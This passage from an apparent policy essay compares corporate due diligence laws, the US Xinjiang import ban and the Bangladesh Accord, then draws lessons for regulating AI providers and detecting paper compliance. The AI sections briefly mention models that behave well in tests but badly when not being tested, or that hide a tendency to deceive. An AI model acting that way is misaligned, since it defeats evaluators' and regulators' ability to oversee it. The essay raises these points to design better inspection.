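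This system depends on outsiders having the time and money to sue. The state doesn't publish a list of the companies that must comply, so campaign groups compiled their own list of 265. *ESG Ratings and the French Duty of Vigilance Law* (Gerner-Beuerle, Gomtsian and Schuster, 2026) counts 13 lawsuits and 10 further formal notices since 2017. At least three of the lawsuits are against the oil company TotalEnergies, so probably fewer than one in twenty of the listed companies has had to defend its plan in court.

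### La Poste has to rewrite its plan

The first ruling on the content of a plan came in December 2023. A union had challenged the 2021 plan of La Poste, the French postal group, and the Paris court ordered the company to revise it. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the order in June 2025. According to Gide's *First judgment on the merits based on the French “duty of vigilance*, the judges found four faults:

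- The risk map was too general and didn't pick out the most serious risks.
- The company hadn't based its checks on suppliers on that map.
- It couldn't show that it had consulted the unions before designing its whistleblowing system.
- It tracked a long list of indicators that had no clear link to the risks.

The first two faults can lead a company to audit the wrong suppliers. Suppose it has 10,000 suppliers, of which 200 pose a serious risk, and can afford 100 audits a year. If its map shows only that suppliers may violate human rights, and the company picks suppliers at random, it will reach about two of the 200. If the map shows which suppliers pose a serious risk, the company can use all 100 audits on them.

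However, the order only required better documents and procedures, and La Poste paid no financial penalty. Baker McKenzie's *France* notes that in 2023 the court also let companies keep their detailed risk map confidential, as long as the published version identifies the risks precisely. An outsider can therefore see whether the new map is more specific, but may not be able to tell whether the auditors use it. More usefully, the appeal judges said that a company's monitoring should explain what effects its measures have had.

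### Yves Rocher pays damages

The first award of damages came on 12 March 2026, nine years after parliament passed the law. It concerned a Turkish factory that made cosmetics for a subsidiary of the Yves Rocher group. In early 2018 the union Petrol-İş signed up 157 of the factory's 379 workers. By September the subsidiary had dismissed at least 132 union members.

Bright, da Graça Pires and Jouen explain in *The Yves Rocher Judgment* that the parent company was at fault because its 2017 and 2018 plans assessed the risks at suppliers but not at its own subsidiaries. The company replied that it had started with the businesses it controlled least. The judges accepted that a company may rank its risks, but not that it may skip a whole category without assessing it.

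It was harder to establish whether a better plan would have saved anyone's job. On this point the full judgment, Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Jugement rendu le 12 Mars 2026* (2026), relies on what the parent company knew and what it had the power to do. Consultants had warned the company in 2012, before it bought the business, that Turkish employers tended to keep unions out. In April 2018 its managers exchanged emails about the risk that labour costs would rise by 40%. After the dismissals it sent in auditors, changed the local management and negotiated a settlement. This convinced the judges that it had always had the power to step in, and they concluded that it could have prevented the harm if it had taken the risk into account.

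Bright and colleagues report two criticisms of this reasoning. The court came close to presuming that a company could have avoided any risk it failed to list. It also treated repairs made after the event as proof that the company could have acted before it.

The timing of the dismissals supports the critics. Of the six workers who won damages, five lost their jobs in 2019, months after the parent company had audited the factory. By then the company knew what was happening, yet the dismissals continued. Another entry in a risk map probably would not have stopped them. The better reason to hold the company liable is that it knew about the problem and did too little, whatever its plan contained.

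#### What the workers received

Eighty-one former employees sued, but 72 of them had already accepted the settlement, so the court refused to hear their claims. Of the other nine, six won €8,000 each, made up of €5,000 for the violation of their union rights and €3,000 for the loss of their jobs. They had asked for up to €70,000. Some of the remaining claims failed because the workers had sent in an identity card but no account of their dismissal. The union received €40,000, and two French campaign groups received the one euro each that they had requested. The total, before legal costs, was

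6 × €8,000 + €40,000 + 2 × €1 = €88,002.

That is too little to deter a company that is worried about its wage bill. Even if the factory had spent only €1 million a year on wages, a 40% rise would have cost it €400,000 a year. Clifford Chance's *French court awards first-ever damages under the French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026) says that the court explained little about how it set these amounts, so other companies can't easily predict what they might owe. The company ordered to pay could still appeal.

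The settlement of March 2019 covered 126 workers and probably did far more for them than the judgment. But it came a year before the claimants sent their formal notice, while the workers were protesting outside the factory and suing in Turkey, so the French law may have had little to do with it. The group sold its Turkish companies in 2024, and the claimants then dropped their request for an order to improve the plan, so the lawsuit couldn't change how the factory operated. It did establish that a French parent company can be liable for what a foreign subsidiary does to its workers, which may make other companies more careful.

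### Two studies of ratings disagree

A court case covers only one company. To find out whether the law changed companies in general, researchers have mostly used ESG ratings, which are scores for companies' environmental, social and governance performance. Two studies published in 2026 reach opposite results, although both use ratings from the same financial data firm, LSEG (formerly Refinitiv).

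Lafarre and Rombouts (2022) matched 64 companies subject to the law with similar companies elsewhere and used difference-in-differences to compare changes in the two groups' human rights scores. The effect was largest among the 24 companies that had scored below average before the law. In 2018 their scores were more than 12 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 100, than the comparison implied they would have been without the law. The 2026 follow-up, in *Civil liability for lead firms in GVCs*, uses revised ratings and again finds significant improvements, especially among companies that had scored badly.

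Gerner-Beuerle and colleagues instead compared large French companies with smaller French ones that fall below the employee thresholds. Their sample has 141 listed companies. They put the overall ratings of the companies covered by the law 12 to 16 percent lower as a result of it. (Their regression table gives the fall as 13.8 to 16.4 points out of 100, which is a larger drop in percentage terms, since the average score was about 60.)

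| | Lafarre and Rombouts | Gerner-Beuerle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Similar companies outside France's law, in Europe or worldwide | Smaller listed French companies |
| Period | 2014–2020 in the first study | 2010–2023 |
| Main measure | Human rights score | Overall rating and its components |
| Result for companies under the law | Higher scores | Lower scores |

The choice of comparison group can explain part of the disagreement. For most of these scores, LSEG ranks companies against others in their industry. A company ahead of 80 of its 100 competitors scores about 80. If 20 of those 80 overtake it by publishing better policies, its score falls to about 60, although it has changed nothing. Smaller French companies often started with low scores and improved over time, so large ones could look worse next to them without behaving any worse.

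Matching can overstate the law's effect. If a French company that usually scores 70 temporarily drops to 40, researchers may match it with a foreign company that always scores 40. When the French company returns to 70, the method counts the 30-point gain as an effect of the law. Lafarre and Rombouts matched companies on three years of scores, which makes this error less likely but doesn't rule it out.

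#### The failed assumption

Difference-in-differences is most convincing when the two groups followed parallel trends before the law. Lafarre and Rombouts report that their groups did. Gerner-Beuerle and colleagues report that the trends in their data differed, and they adjust their estimates for this.

The adjustment can make a large difference. Suppose that before the law the scores of large companies rose by 4 points a year and those of small ones by 2. Afterwards, the large companies gain 1 point a year and the small ones still gain 2. The adjusted method expects the large companies to keep pulling ahead by 2 points a year, but they fall behind by 1. After five years the estimated effect is

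5 × (1 − 2) − 5 × (4 − 2) = −15.

If the law slowed the large companies down, that answer is right. But they may have slowed down because they were already near the top of the scale, in which case the law caused none of the fall. Gerner-Beuerle and colleagues got similar results when they used only the 59 companies with ratings for the whole period. That makes it less likely that newly rated companies distorted the result, but it doesn't show how the large companies' scores would have developed without the law.

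#### Two readings of lower scores

Gerner-Beuerle and colleagues don't conclude that companies treated people worse. They offer two other readings, which could both be true.

One possible explanation for lower scores is that companies stopped tailoring their work to the rating formulas. If a rating firm gives points for having a certain policy, managers have a reason to adopt it whether or not it helps anyone. Once the company could also be sued, its staff may have spent more time on risks that might end up in court and less on collecting points. The score would then fall even if conduct stayed the same or improved.

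The ratings may instead have become more accurate. A vigilance plan has to name a company's risks, and unions and campaign groups can challenge a vague plan. A rating firm that reads the plan may learn about problems it had missed. In that case, the law gave rating firms better information, but companies may not have changed what they did.

Some of the detailed results fit these readings. Most lawsuits concern harm to identifiable people, partly because French judges have made it hard to sue over general harm. For example, when a group of local authorities sued TotalEnergies over its contribution to global warming, the appeal court let only the City of Paris continue. One would therefore expect the law to affect social scores more than emissions scores, and it did. The social score was about 24 points lower, while the changes in emissions and governance scores were not statistically significant.

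The human rights results are much less consistent. LSEG's human rights policy score was about 38 points lower, with a very wide margin of error, while the human rights score from a second rating firm, S&P Global, was about 5 points higher. Gerner-Beuerle and colleagues also had no data to test whether companies had stopped tailoring their work to the formulas. If that explanation is right, scores should have fallen most at companies that tied their executives' pay to ESG ratings.

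#### Why ratings can't settle it

Lafarre and Rombouts think the higher scores in their data are more likely to reflect better procedures, disclosure and internal risk management than less harm. Both studies are right not to treat the ratings as a measure of how workers are doing.

The ratings depend heavily on what companies publish. LSEG's human rights policy score, for example, measures whether a company has an effective policy to exclude forced labour and guarantee freedom of association. Yves Rocher had a code of conduct even while its subsidiary was dismissing union members. LSEG also counts scandals reported in the media, but the French sample has only about eight a year, far too few to show a trend.

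A convincing study would have to measure what happens to workers. It could compare dismissals of union members, injuries or unpaid overtime at factories that supply companies covered by the law and at factories that don't, before and after 2017. Guoman She's study of the California reporting law comes closer than either French study, because she looked at the suppliers themselves.

### What companies say they do, and what it costs

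Interviews give a better idea of what happens inside companies. *The 2017 French Duty of Vigilance Law*, by de Saint-Affrique, draws on interviews with managers at 20 companies about their response to the law. The companies directly subject to it had all drawn up a risk map, built vigilance into their purchasing and trained staff. L'Oréal carries out about 1,200 social audits a year. The supermarket group Auchan won't sell Brazilian beef from cattle fed on soy grown in the Cerrado, a region with illegal deforestation.

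Refusing to buy something is a real change in conduct, but it is less clear how much of the other reported conduct the law caused. Some companies had visited and checked their suppliers for years and only renamed these practices. The interviews also rely on what managers chose to tell a researcher about their own employer.

Most of the companies track their own activity, such as the number of audits or the share of suppliers assessed. Many admitted that they don't yet measure the effect on people. If a company doubled its audits from 600 to 1,200 while the number of factories with locked fire exits stayed at 50, its indicators would show a success.

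Some of the companies interviewed were too small for the law to apply, but their large customers now ask them for more information about their suppliers. One of these small companies, the freight company Clasquin, has its social and environmental indicators independently audited and uses them to meet such requests. The law's wider reach is welcome, but it means that the smaller French companies that Gerner-Beuerle and colleagues used for comparison may also have been affected.

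Companies often object that due diligence will make them less competitive. Reinsberg and Steinert (2025), in *The French duty of vigilance law*, compared French companies covered by the law with those that weren't, using data on 11,504 firms. They found no significant effect on the likelihood that a company made a profit. That likelihood fell slightly in the years before the law, perhaps because companies were preparing for it, but the fall didn't last.

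This is reassuring, but the main measure would miss a fall in a company's annual profit from €100 million to €20 million, because the company would still be profitable. However, Reinsberg and Steinert also found no effect on what drives profits, and Gerner-Beuerle and colleagues found none on return on assets or market value relative to assets. The law probably cost most companies little. That could mean that protecting workers costs less than companies feared, or that many companies did little beyond writing a plan.

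### Germany and Norway

Germany and Norway gave enforcement to public authorities, which should help workers who can't afford to sue. The German law took effect in 2023 for companies with at least 3,000 employees in the country, and a year later for those with at least 1,000. Companies that broke it could face fines and lose access to public contracts. Norway's law covers some companies with as few as about 50 employees and lets anyone ask a company how it deals with human rights risks.

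The German and Norwegian authorities had done little about companies' conduct by November 2025, according to Walk Free's *Beyond Compliance*. The German government had postponed enforcement of the reporting duty and promised not to punish late reports filed by the end of 2025. It had also introduced a bill to abolish the reporting duty retroactively and narrow the range of penalties. Norway's Consumer Authority had issued its first penalties in 2024, against a company that hadn't answered a request for information, a failure that is much easier to prove than a poor effort to protect workers.

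Walk Free, which campaigns against modern slavery, and the research platform Wikirate also compared 99 company statements published under the French, German and Norwegian due diligence laws with 126 published under the UK and Australian reporting laws. They found that 78% of companies under the due diligence laws described a way for workers in their supply chain to report abuse, as did 41% under the reporting laws.

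Walk Free warns that the figures behind this seemingly large gap aren't directly comparable. The laws cover different companies, and the statements come from different periods. A French company with 10,000 employees may well have had a complaints line before any law required one, while a small British firm may not.

Differences between the three due diligence laws are more informative:

| Share of companies that reported | Germany | France | Norway |
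|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation of workers | 58% | 26% | 24% |
| A complaints channel open to supply-chain workers | 97% | 81% | 59% |
| How they identify risks | 61% | 58% | 78% |

Companies tended to report most fully on whatever their law spelled out. German law explicitly required them to disclose incidents, and Norwegian law had the most detailed rules on identifying risks. With only 31 German, 31 French and 37 Norwegian statements, small differences are not meaningful, but the gap on exploitation is too large to dismiss. The German figure on exploitation almost certainly reflects more candid reporting rather than worse treatment of workers. The bill before the German parliament would have removed the disclosure duty that produced that figure.

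In their statements, companies disclosed much less about what they did for the people affected. About three-quarters of the 99 companies mentioned a process for putting harm right, but only 11% of those, or about eight companies, described remedies for the workers themselves, such as compensation. Very few companies published figures on how many workers used their complaints channel, so a reader can't tell whether workers know about the channel or trust it.

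### The EU directive after the 2026 cuts

In 2024 the EU adopted a directive that would extend due diligence duties to all its member states, then cut it back before any company had to comply. The amendments entered into force on 18 March 2026, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*.

An EU company now falls under the directive only if it has 5,000 employees and annual turnover of more than €1.5 billion. Eubelius' *Omnibus I package* gives the earlier limits as 1,000 employees and €450 million. Non-EU companies are covered if their turnover within the EU is €1.5 billion, and separate rules apply to some franchise and licensing businesses. Member states have until 26 July 2028 to write the directive into national law, and companies must comply from 26 July 2029.

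Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *CSDDD Omnibus* cites a count by the research group SOMO that 2,907 companies still meet the thresholds, about 70% fewer than before. They belong to 1,447 corporate groups, a third of which are headquartered outside the EU. This helps to explain why the directive is also the subject of a trade dispute. American business groups called it a threat to the US economy and American sovereignty in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Joint Trade Association Letter to Senate Leadership re EU CSDDD* (November 2026). García Esteban (2026) points out in *EU Trade Deals Must Uphold The Due Diligence Rules Europe Passed* that the EU has already promised the United States that the directive won't unduly restrict transatlantic trade. He adds that new Chinese rules restrict the supply-chain information companies would need to comply with the directive.

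Unlike France's law, the directive relies on public authorities, which each member state must appoint. Reed Smith's *EU approves Omnibus I CSRD and CS3D* explains that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company with turnover of €1.5 billion, the maximum is €45 million, about 500 times what Yves Rocher had to pay. Whether companies take these fines seriously will depend on whether the authorities impose them, and the record in Germany and Norway isn't encouraging.

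The amendments also removed the requirement that every member state let victims sue for damages, leaving the matter to national law. Rühl (2026) argues in *The King is Dead, Long Live the King* that member states should provide for such claims anyway and ensure that victims can pursue them effectively in European courts.

The original directive would also have made member states apply their own liability rules even when the harm happened abroad, and the deletion of that requirement may matter just as much. Normally a court applies the law of the country where the damage occurred. Yves Rocher argued that the Turkish workers were subject to Turkish law, which by its account gave them two years to sue. The first of them went to court about four years after the dismissals began. They could continue only because the judges decided that the French law overrides foreign law, and a court in another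 member state may not decide the same about its own law.

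## Import bans, factory agreements and what carries over to AI

The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act attaches to goods, so the American customs officers who enforce it, unlike French judges in vigilance cases, don't have to decide whether a company tried hard enough. The Bangladesh Accord, a contract between clothing brands and trade unions, attaches to factory buildings. Both have changed conduct more visibly than most firm-wide laws. There is good evidence that the factory agreements made work safer, but very little that the import ban has helped workers in Xinjiang.

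### The US ban on goods from Xinjiang

The act took effect in June 2022. It covers anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, a region of western China, or by companies on a published list. The US government has concluded that the Chinese state forces Uyghurs and other minorities there to work, so the act presumes that the goods involve forced labour. Customs keeps them out unless the importer proves otherwise with "clear and convincing evidence".

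The United States has banned goods made with forced labour since 1930, but under the older law customs must first have grounds to suspect particular goods. Such grounds are hard to find in Xinjiang because state coercion makes it impossible to interview workers freely, according to *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Under the Act's presumption that goods from Xinjiang are made with forced labour, customs only has to find out where the cotton grew, not whether a worker had a choice.

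*New Compliance Tools* (McAllister, Akers and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. If customs suspects that a shipment of shirts contains Xinjiang cotton, it detains the shirts, and the importer has 30 days to respond. The importer can show that the cotton came from somewhere else, in which case the law doesn't apply. Or it can accept the link with Xinjiang and try to prove that the work was voluntary, which is much harder because a gap in one supplier's records can undermine the whole case. If customs has already established the link, it refuses entry, and the importer can export the shirts, destroy them or protest within 180 days.

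By January 2026 customs had reviewed more than 18,000 shipments worth $3.81 billion, as Miller (2026) reports in *CBP Updates UFLPA Statistics Dashboard*. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) counts about 7,325 in fiscal year 2025, over 50% more than the year before. About 6.5% of those eventually entered the country. The official figures don't separate the successful importers who proved that the work was voluntary from those who showed that the law didn't apply.

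The yearly total obscures a sharp fall during 2025. The Capitol Forum found that customs stopped 40% fewer shipments from March to July 2025 than in the same months of 2024, and CSIS reports that customs stopped only 14 in July. In the last three months of 2025, customs flagged goods worth $69 million, about 25% of the quarterly average since the law took effect. Weaker enforcement is the likelier explanation. Importers may have been buying less from Xinjiang, but they are unlikely to have cut their purchases so much within a few months.

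On 31 July, the government made its largest single addition to the list, taking it from 144 companies to 187 (*US bars imports from 43 more companies over China's alleged forced labor*, 2026). It added three Chinese genomics companies in October, according to Newsroom America.

#### What importers changed

CSIS describes a BBC test of tomato paste sold as Italian in Britain, the EU and the United States. Some of the British and EU products, but none of the American ones, contained Chinese tomatoes, which supply-chain research traced to Xinjiang. The BBC had no results from before the law, so American shops may always have used different suppliers, but the contrast fits the other evidence. American imports of cotton clothing from China fell in the law's first two years. When customs began to detain flooring it suspected of containing Xinjiang plastic, vinyl flooring imports fell by 48% from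 a year earlier.

Companies seem to respond more to a government listing of a supplier than to published research about it. In 2022 researchers found that a Chinese parts maker that used state labour transfers was supplying a German car manufacturer. The manufacturer reported the problem to American customs only after the government had listed the parts maker in December 2023. The manufacturer then replaced the part in cars waiting at the port.

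Most importers still don't look far down their supply chains. In a 2023 survey by the accounting firm KPMG, 69% of companies checked their suppliers against the list, but 68% examined only their first one or two tiers of suppliers. *Combating Forced Labor in Global Supply Chains* (Greenfield, Sytsma and colleagues, 2025) similarly concludes that direct imports from Xinjiang fell, but that deeper ties to the region will be difficult to remove.

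#### Where the goods went instead

An importer whose shipment is stopped can often sell it elsewhere. In the KPMG survey, 45% of companies that had a shipment stopped re-exported it. This weakens the law by reducing what importers lose when they are caught. Suppose an importer saves $10,000 on a $200,000 shipment by using Xinjiang cotton, and customs stops 10% of such shipments. If the importer loses the whole shipment, the expected loss is $20,000, which is more than it saves. If it can resell the goods in another country at a 20% loss, the expected loss is only $4,000, and using Xinjiang cotton is still profitable.

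Manufacturers can also comply with an import ban by splitting their production by market. Imagine a solar company that buys 400 tonnes of silicon from Xinjiang and 600 from elsewhere, and sells 30% of its panels in the United States. It can make its American panels from 300 tonnes of the non-Xinjiang silicon and use all the Xinjiang silicon in panels for other countries. Its American panels then comply with the ban, but it buys as much from Xinjiang as before. CSIS reports that the leading Chinese solar manufacturers have set up separate production lines for the United States.

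The solar industry shows signs of a larger shift. Xinjiang's share of the world's capacity to make solar-grade silicon fell from about 41% in 2021 to 24.8% in 2025. However, a share can fall just because factories elsewhere grow faster. Xinjiang's share of China's production of the cruder silicon from which solar-grade silicon is made also rose to 53%.

None of this shows that fewer people in Xinjiang are forced to work. Chinese government reports suggest that state agencies made more than 3 million labour transfers in 2023, many more than in 2022. CSIS argues that it is unfair to judge an import law by whether it ends a foreign government's policy, and calls the law's impact "enormous". The first point is reasonable, but the evidence supports an enormous impact only on what some American importers buy.

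The EU's ban on goods made with forced labour applies from 2027 and may close one of the main alternative markets for these goods. CSIS urges other governments to include in their own bans a presumption that goods from Xinjiang are made with forced labour. Without that presumption, officials would have to prove forced labour case by case in a region where they can't investigate freely.

### The Bangladesh Accord

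In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. IndustriALL, one of the unions that negotiated the Accord, reports in *Thirteen years on* that the agreement came into force the next month with 43 brands.

Under the Accord, independent engineers inspect each factory and list its faults, such as a missing fire door. The factory gets a repair plan with deadlines, and anyone can look up its progress online. If it refuses to make repairs, every brand in the agreement must stop buying from it. The Worker Rights Consortium's *Binding Safety Accords Transform Death Traps into Safe Factories* adds that brands must pay prices high enough to support safe workplaces.

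The unions can take a brand that breaks its promises to arbitration, a private process with a binding result. IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* reports that they have done so and that the brands involved paid more than $2.3 million towards repairs. But a factory can lose its customers without anyone first winning a case.

Anner's *Binding Power* (2018) reports that by 2018 the engineers had found 131,953 serious hazards in 1,621 factories and confirmed repairs to 97,235 (74%). The brands had dropped 96 factories. The International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* gives an average repair rate of 81% across 1,766 factories in September 2026. The difference between the two rates doesn't measure progress since 2018, partly because the organisation changed its method of calculation in January.

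These are repairs to buildings, which are better evidence than a company's description of its policies. There is also some evidence that deaths fell. Labour organisations counted at least 128 in the industry in the year before the collapse. A campaigner told Devex in 2018 that about 40 workers had died in safety-related incidents in garment factories in the five years after it. The two counts may use different definitions, and a single large fire could have reversed the comparison, but the difference is large.

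The agreement has since become less independent. In 2019, after threats from the government, the brands and unions agreed to hand over daily operations to a new council. Factory owners help to govern it, and worker organisations' share of the votes fell from a half to a third. Clean Clothes Campaign, Maquila Solidarity Network and Worker Rights Consortium's *Backsliding Toward Disaster?* (2025) complains that the council now penalises dangerous factories more slowly and less strictly, and that a boiler safety programme was subject to long delays. These groups have campaigned for the Accord for years, but their account is plausible because the owners of inspected factories now have a say over the inspectors.

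The Accord also leaves out most of the textile mills and dyeing plants further up the supply chain, unless they share a site with a covered factory. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Keep all workers safe* records around 50 incidents at such mills and plants from 2021 to 2025.

#### A randomised trial of safety committees

The strongest evidence on factories comes from a rival agreement, the Alliance, which 29 mostly North American companies formed because they rejected the Accord's terms. For *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024), the economist Laura Boudreau worked with the Alliance to study safety committees. Bangladeshi law required factories with at least 50 workers to have a committee of workers and managers, but the government rarely enforced the rule.

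Boudreau randomly chose 41 of 84 factories to take part in the Alliance's enforcement programme first, while the other 43 waited. Each participating committee received two days of training, wrote a plan and then had to send the Alliance evidence of every required activity for six months. A factory that repeatedly failed to send this evidence risked losing all 29 buyers. Because the order was random, Boudreau didn't have to assume parallel trends, which causes so much trouble in the French studies.

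After about five months, 56% of committees in the programme had assessed their factory's risks at least once, compared with 15% in the other group. Overall compliance with the law was 0.22 standard deviations higher in the programme group (a standard deviation measures how much factories typically differ). Factories in the programme also scored about 0.16 standard deviations higher on a safety index that included spot checks on the factory floor. Their workers were more likely to use guarded machines and wear protective equipment.

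Boudreau also collected records from 62 factory clinics. About 9 of every 1,000 workers in the programme visited the clinic each day, compared with about 11 in the comparison group. But officially recorded injuries rose from about 2 to 2.5 per 1,000 workers a month. That rise could easily be due to chance, and it came from minor injuries, which workers may have become more willing to report. A government that judged the programme by the official injury records might have concluded that it made factories more dangerous.

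The programme didn't detectably reduce wages, employment or productivity, but its benefits were small. About ten months after it started, the difference in safety had halved and was no longer statistically significant. Nearly all the improvement in compliance came from factories whose managers already met regularly with workers. Badly managed factories hardly improved, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs, at least at first.

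Some factories complied only on paper, even though they risked losing 29 buyers. Thirteen of the 36 committees that had joined the programme by the second visit had not assessed any risks, but the Alliance had recorded all thirteen as having done so. Boudreau's team found a couple of falsified records and a few cases in which managers had done the assessment without the committee. The Alliance had relied heavily on evidence that factories sent by email.

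#### Wages and jobs across the industry

For the industry as a whole, the evidence is harder to interpret. *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2023) uses six rounds of a national labour survey and the same extended form of difference-in-differences as Baik and colleagues. It compares garment workers with other workers, both in the main export districts and in the rest of the country. Working conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations, and wages rose by about 10%.

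The estimate includes the effects of everything that followed the disaster, including a rise in the minimum wage, so we can't attribute all of it to the safety agreements. The wage result also depends on which workers garment workers are compared with. An earlier draft of the study (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020) compared them with workers in a selected mix of other industries and found that women's wages had fallen by 2016. The improvement in working conditions is more reliable because it appears in both versions.

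Jobs are the main worry. Grier, Mahmood and Powell (2023) estimate in *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* that by 2016 Bangladesh had 33.3% fewer garment factories and 28.3% fewer garment jobs than it would have had without the response to the disaster. If the industry employed 4 million people, this implies that it would otherwise have employed about 5.6 million, not that 28% of workers lost their jobs. The industry had been growing very fast, so the estimate depends heavily on how long that growth would have continued.

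The surviving factories seem to have coped. In *The Impact of Accord & Alliance Compliance Measures on RMG Firm Performance*, Hossain, Iqbal and Chowdhury (2025) compared 179 factories in the two agreements with 143 others. They found that labour productivity rose in the covered factories and that the agreements had no significant effect on profits. But many factories had to pay for the repairs themselves. Managers who spoke to researchers for an LSE article said their buyers had given them no financial help.

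### Facts, sites and consequences

The import ban and the factory agreements have three features that most firm-level reporting lacks.

| | What an outsider can check | Where | What happens without a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on Xinjiang goods | Where the materials came from | One region and the listed companies | Customs stops the shipment |
| Bangladesh Accord | Whether the factory has made its repairs | Each named factory | Brands stop buying |
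| California's supply-chain act | Whether a statement covers five topics | The company's website | Nothing |
| French vigilance law | Whether the plan is adequate and the company follows it | The whole group and its regular suppliers | Nothing |

Inspections and import rules can focus on facts that are easy to check at the expense of important ones that aren't. An engineer can see a locked fire exit but not a supervisor who threatens workers. Customs can establish that cotton came from Xinjiang without knowing how the people who picked it were treated. Some farms in the region may use only willing workers, but the American law blocks their cotton too unless the importer can prove that the workers were willing.

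A ban on a region also gives employers there little reward for improving. The older American law rewards improvement better because it can target a single company. McAllister and colleagues report that in 2026 customs relaxed an order against a palm oil producer after concluding that the producer had dealt with the forced labour.

### How far the comparison reaches

The studies of factories and imports contain no data on AI companies, so the comparison with AI that follows is inference. The studies can only suggest which mechanisms might work.

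#### The balance of power is reversed

The Alliance's 29 members bought most of the clothing that North America imported from Bangladesh, and they had 600 to 700 factories to choose from. If they suspend a factory that sells them 60% of its shirts, it may have to close, while each member can move its orders elsewhere.

An employer worried about its hiring tool has no such power over the company that trained the underlying model. If a model provider has 18,000 customers of equal size and one leaves, it loses less than 0.006% of its revenue. If 500 employers left together, it would lose under 3%. Those employers would also have to switch to one of a handful of other providers, and any software built on the old model would need retesting.

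Some deployers, such as national governments and huge software companies, can make demands of AI providers, and competition between providers gives smaller deployers some choice. Deployers can therefore put some pressure on providers, though less than clothing brands can put on factories. This pressure will probably work best on problems that hurt the deployers themselves, such as bias that exposes them to lawsuits.

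The model provider is usually in the brands' position. It can close the account of a software firm that sells an untested hiring tool and lose almost nothing. A binding agreement in which providers promised to do this might work rather like the Accord, but somebody would still have to enforce it, as the unions did with the brands. Customers are too weak to do that, so it would fall mainly to governments, which can block a model from the market as customs blocks a shipment. The European Commission already has this power.

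#### Model providers and smelters

Model providers look more like the smelters in the conflict minerals system than like garment factories. Providers and smelters are few and supply many companies, and training hides the origin of data as refining hides the origin of minerals. A software firm can't tell from a finished model whose text it was trained on. If a law covers training data or a dangerous ability in the weights, the provider is the right place to check.

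The comparison fails for harms that depend on how a model is used. Once a smelter has turned ore into tin, the phone maker cannot change whether an armed group profited from the mine. But an employer can make an acceptable model discriminate against job applicants by giving it a badly written instruction, and a certificate for the model would not help an applicant rejected as a result. Inspecting the provider can replace some checks on deployers, but not checks on the deployers' own choices.

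#### Change, visibility and recall

A fire door that works in March will probably still work in June. The Accord's engineers have made 76,804 inspections, about 43 for each factory now covered, or roughly three a year. The true average is probably lower, because the total may include factories that have left. Three inspections a year would be far too few for a model whose provider changes the weights every week. If an evaluation takes six weeks, the provider may have replaced the model six times before the results arrive. An AI inspector would need to rerun the important tests automatically on each new version, or the law would have to limit how much a provider could change between inspections.

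AI is easier to inspect than a factory in some respects. Every copy of a model is identical, computers can log every decision, and an evaluator can repeat a test a thousand times without visiting a site. But the results are harder to interpret. An inspector can see that a factory door is locked, whereas a model that behaves well in a thousand tests may behave badly in the next situation, or whenever it isn't being tested. The easiest facts to check are about the company, such as whether a test environment had a route to the internet or who approved a release.

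Some AI harms are also easier to stop or undo than others. A provider can switch off a model on its own servers within minutes, much faster than anyone can repair a factory. If the weights are to be published, the only chance to stop the model is before release, just as customs has to act before a shipment leaves the port. Switching off a hiring tool doesn't give a rejected applicant the job, though compensation may help.

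### Lessons that survive

Reversing the burden of proof could work for some AI duties, but a general presumption that models are dangerous would be a mistake. If 90 of every 100 shipments from a region involve forced labour, presuming that all of them do is wrong about 10. If 2 of every 100 models are dangerous, presuming that all of them are is wrong about 98. The developers of those 98 would have to prove that something bad won't happen, which is much harder than proving where cotton grew. The presumption should therefore cover only narrow facts that a company can document. For instance, a regulator might treat a test environment as unsafe, and forbid tests of dangerous abilities there, until the developer shows that it is isolated.

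The consequence should also be automatic. A developer that couldn't show isolation would have to wait, even if no one had been harmed or could afford to sue. This part of the import ban transfers most easily to AI because it doesn't depend on customers having any power.

Inspectors still have to examine the site or system itself. The Alliance had named sites, clear duties and a severe penalty, but its records on 13 committees were still wrong. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it accepted emailed logs without inspecting the system. The regulator should also keep the companies it inspects out of the inspectorate's management. This matters more in AI than in Bangladesh because the inspected AI companies are the powerful ones.

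The badly managed factories in Boudreau's study suggest that small deployers, even under pressure, may respond to a duty to assess their hiring tools by producing a document and improving nothing. This is another reason to leave technical testing to the supplier and give small firms simple duties they can perform, such as recording whom they reject.

Bans also move some of the harm elsewhere. A provider facing a strict rule in Europe could sell a safer version there and keep selling the original in other countries, much as solar companies split their production. The rule would still protect European job applicants from discrimination, but it would protect Europeans much less from cyberattacks, because an attacker could use the original version from abroad.

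## Paper compliance in AI and how to detect it

A few factories in Boudreau's trial falsified their records, but a company can comply on paper without any fraud. It can write a sincere policy, set up the committee the policy describes and keep accurate minutes, while the people who build and release its products work as they did before.

### How a procedure becomes proof

The sociologist Lauren Edelman traced this process among American employers, beginning with *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992). Civil rights law banned discrimination at work but didn't define it precisely or tell employers how to prevent it. Personnel managers and lawyers had to decide what compliance meant, and they recommended measures that were easy to set up, such as a written policy, a complaints procedure or an equal opportunity office. Once most large employers had these, judges began to treat them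 as evidence that an employer was fair, so employers had in effect helped to set the standard that courts applied to them.

*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) examined 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges became more likely over time to infer that an employer had treated workers fairly from the mere existence of a procedure. They did this most when the worker had little power and when the case depended on something nobody could observe directly. An AI regulator will face the same temptation, because it can't see whether a model has a hidden tendency to deceive but can easily confirm that the company has a procedure for finding one.

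The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec is harsher about companies' motives. She argues in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that internal compliance programmes do little to prevent misconduct and survive largely because they make companies look legitimate and reduce their liability. US sentencing guidelines, for example, can lower the fine for a convicted company that had an effective compliance programme, perhaps from $10–20 million to $4–8 million. If a court can't tell an effective programme from a cosmetic one, a company can get the same reduction for less money with the cosmetic one.

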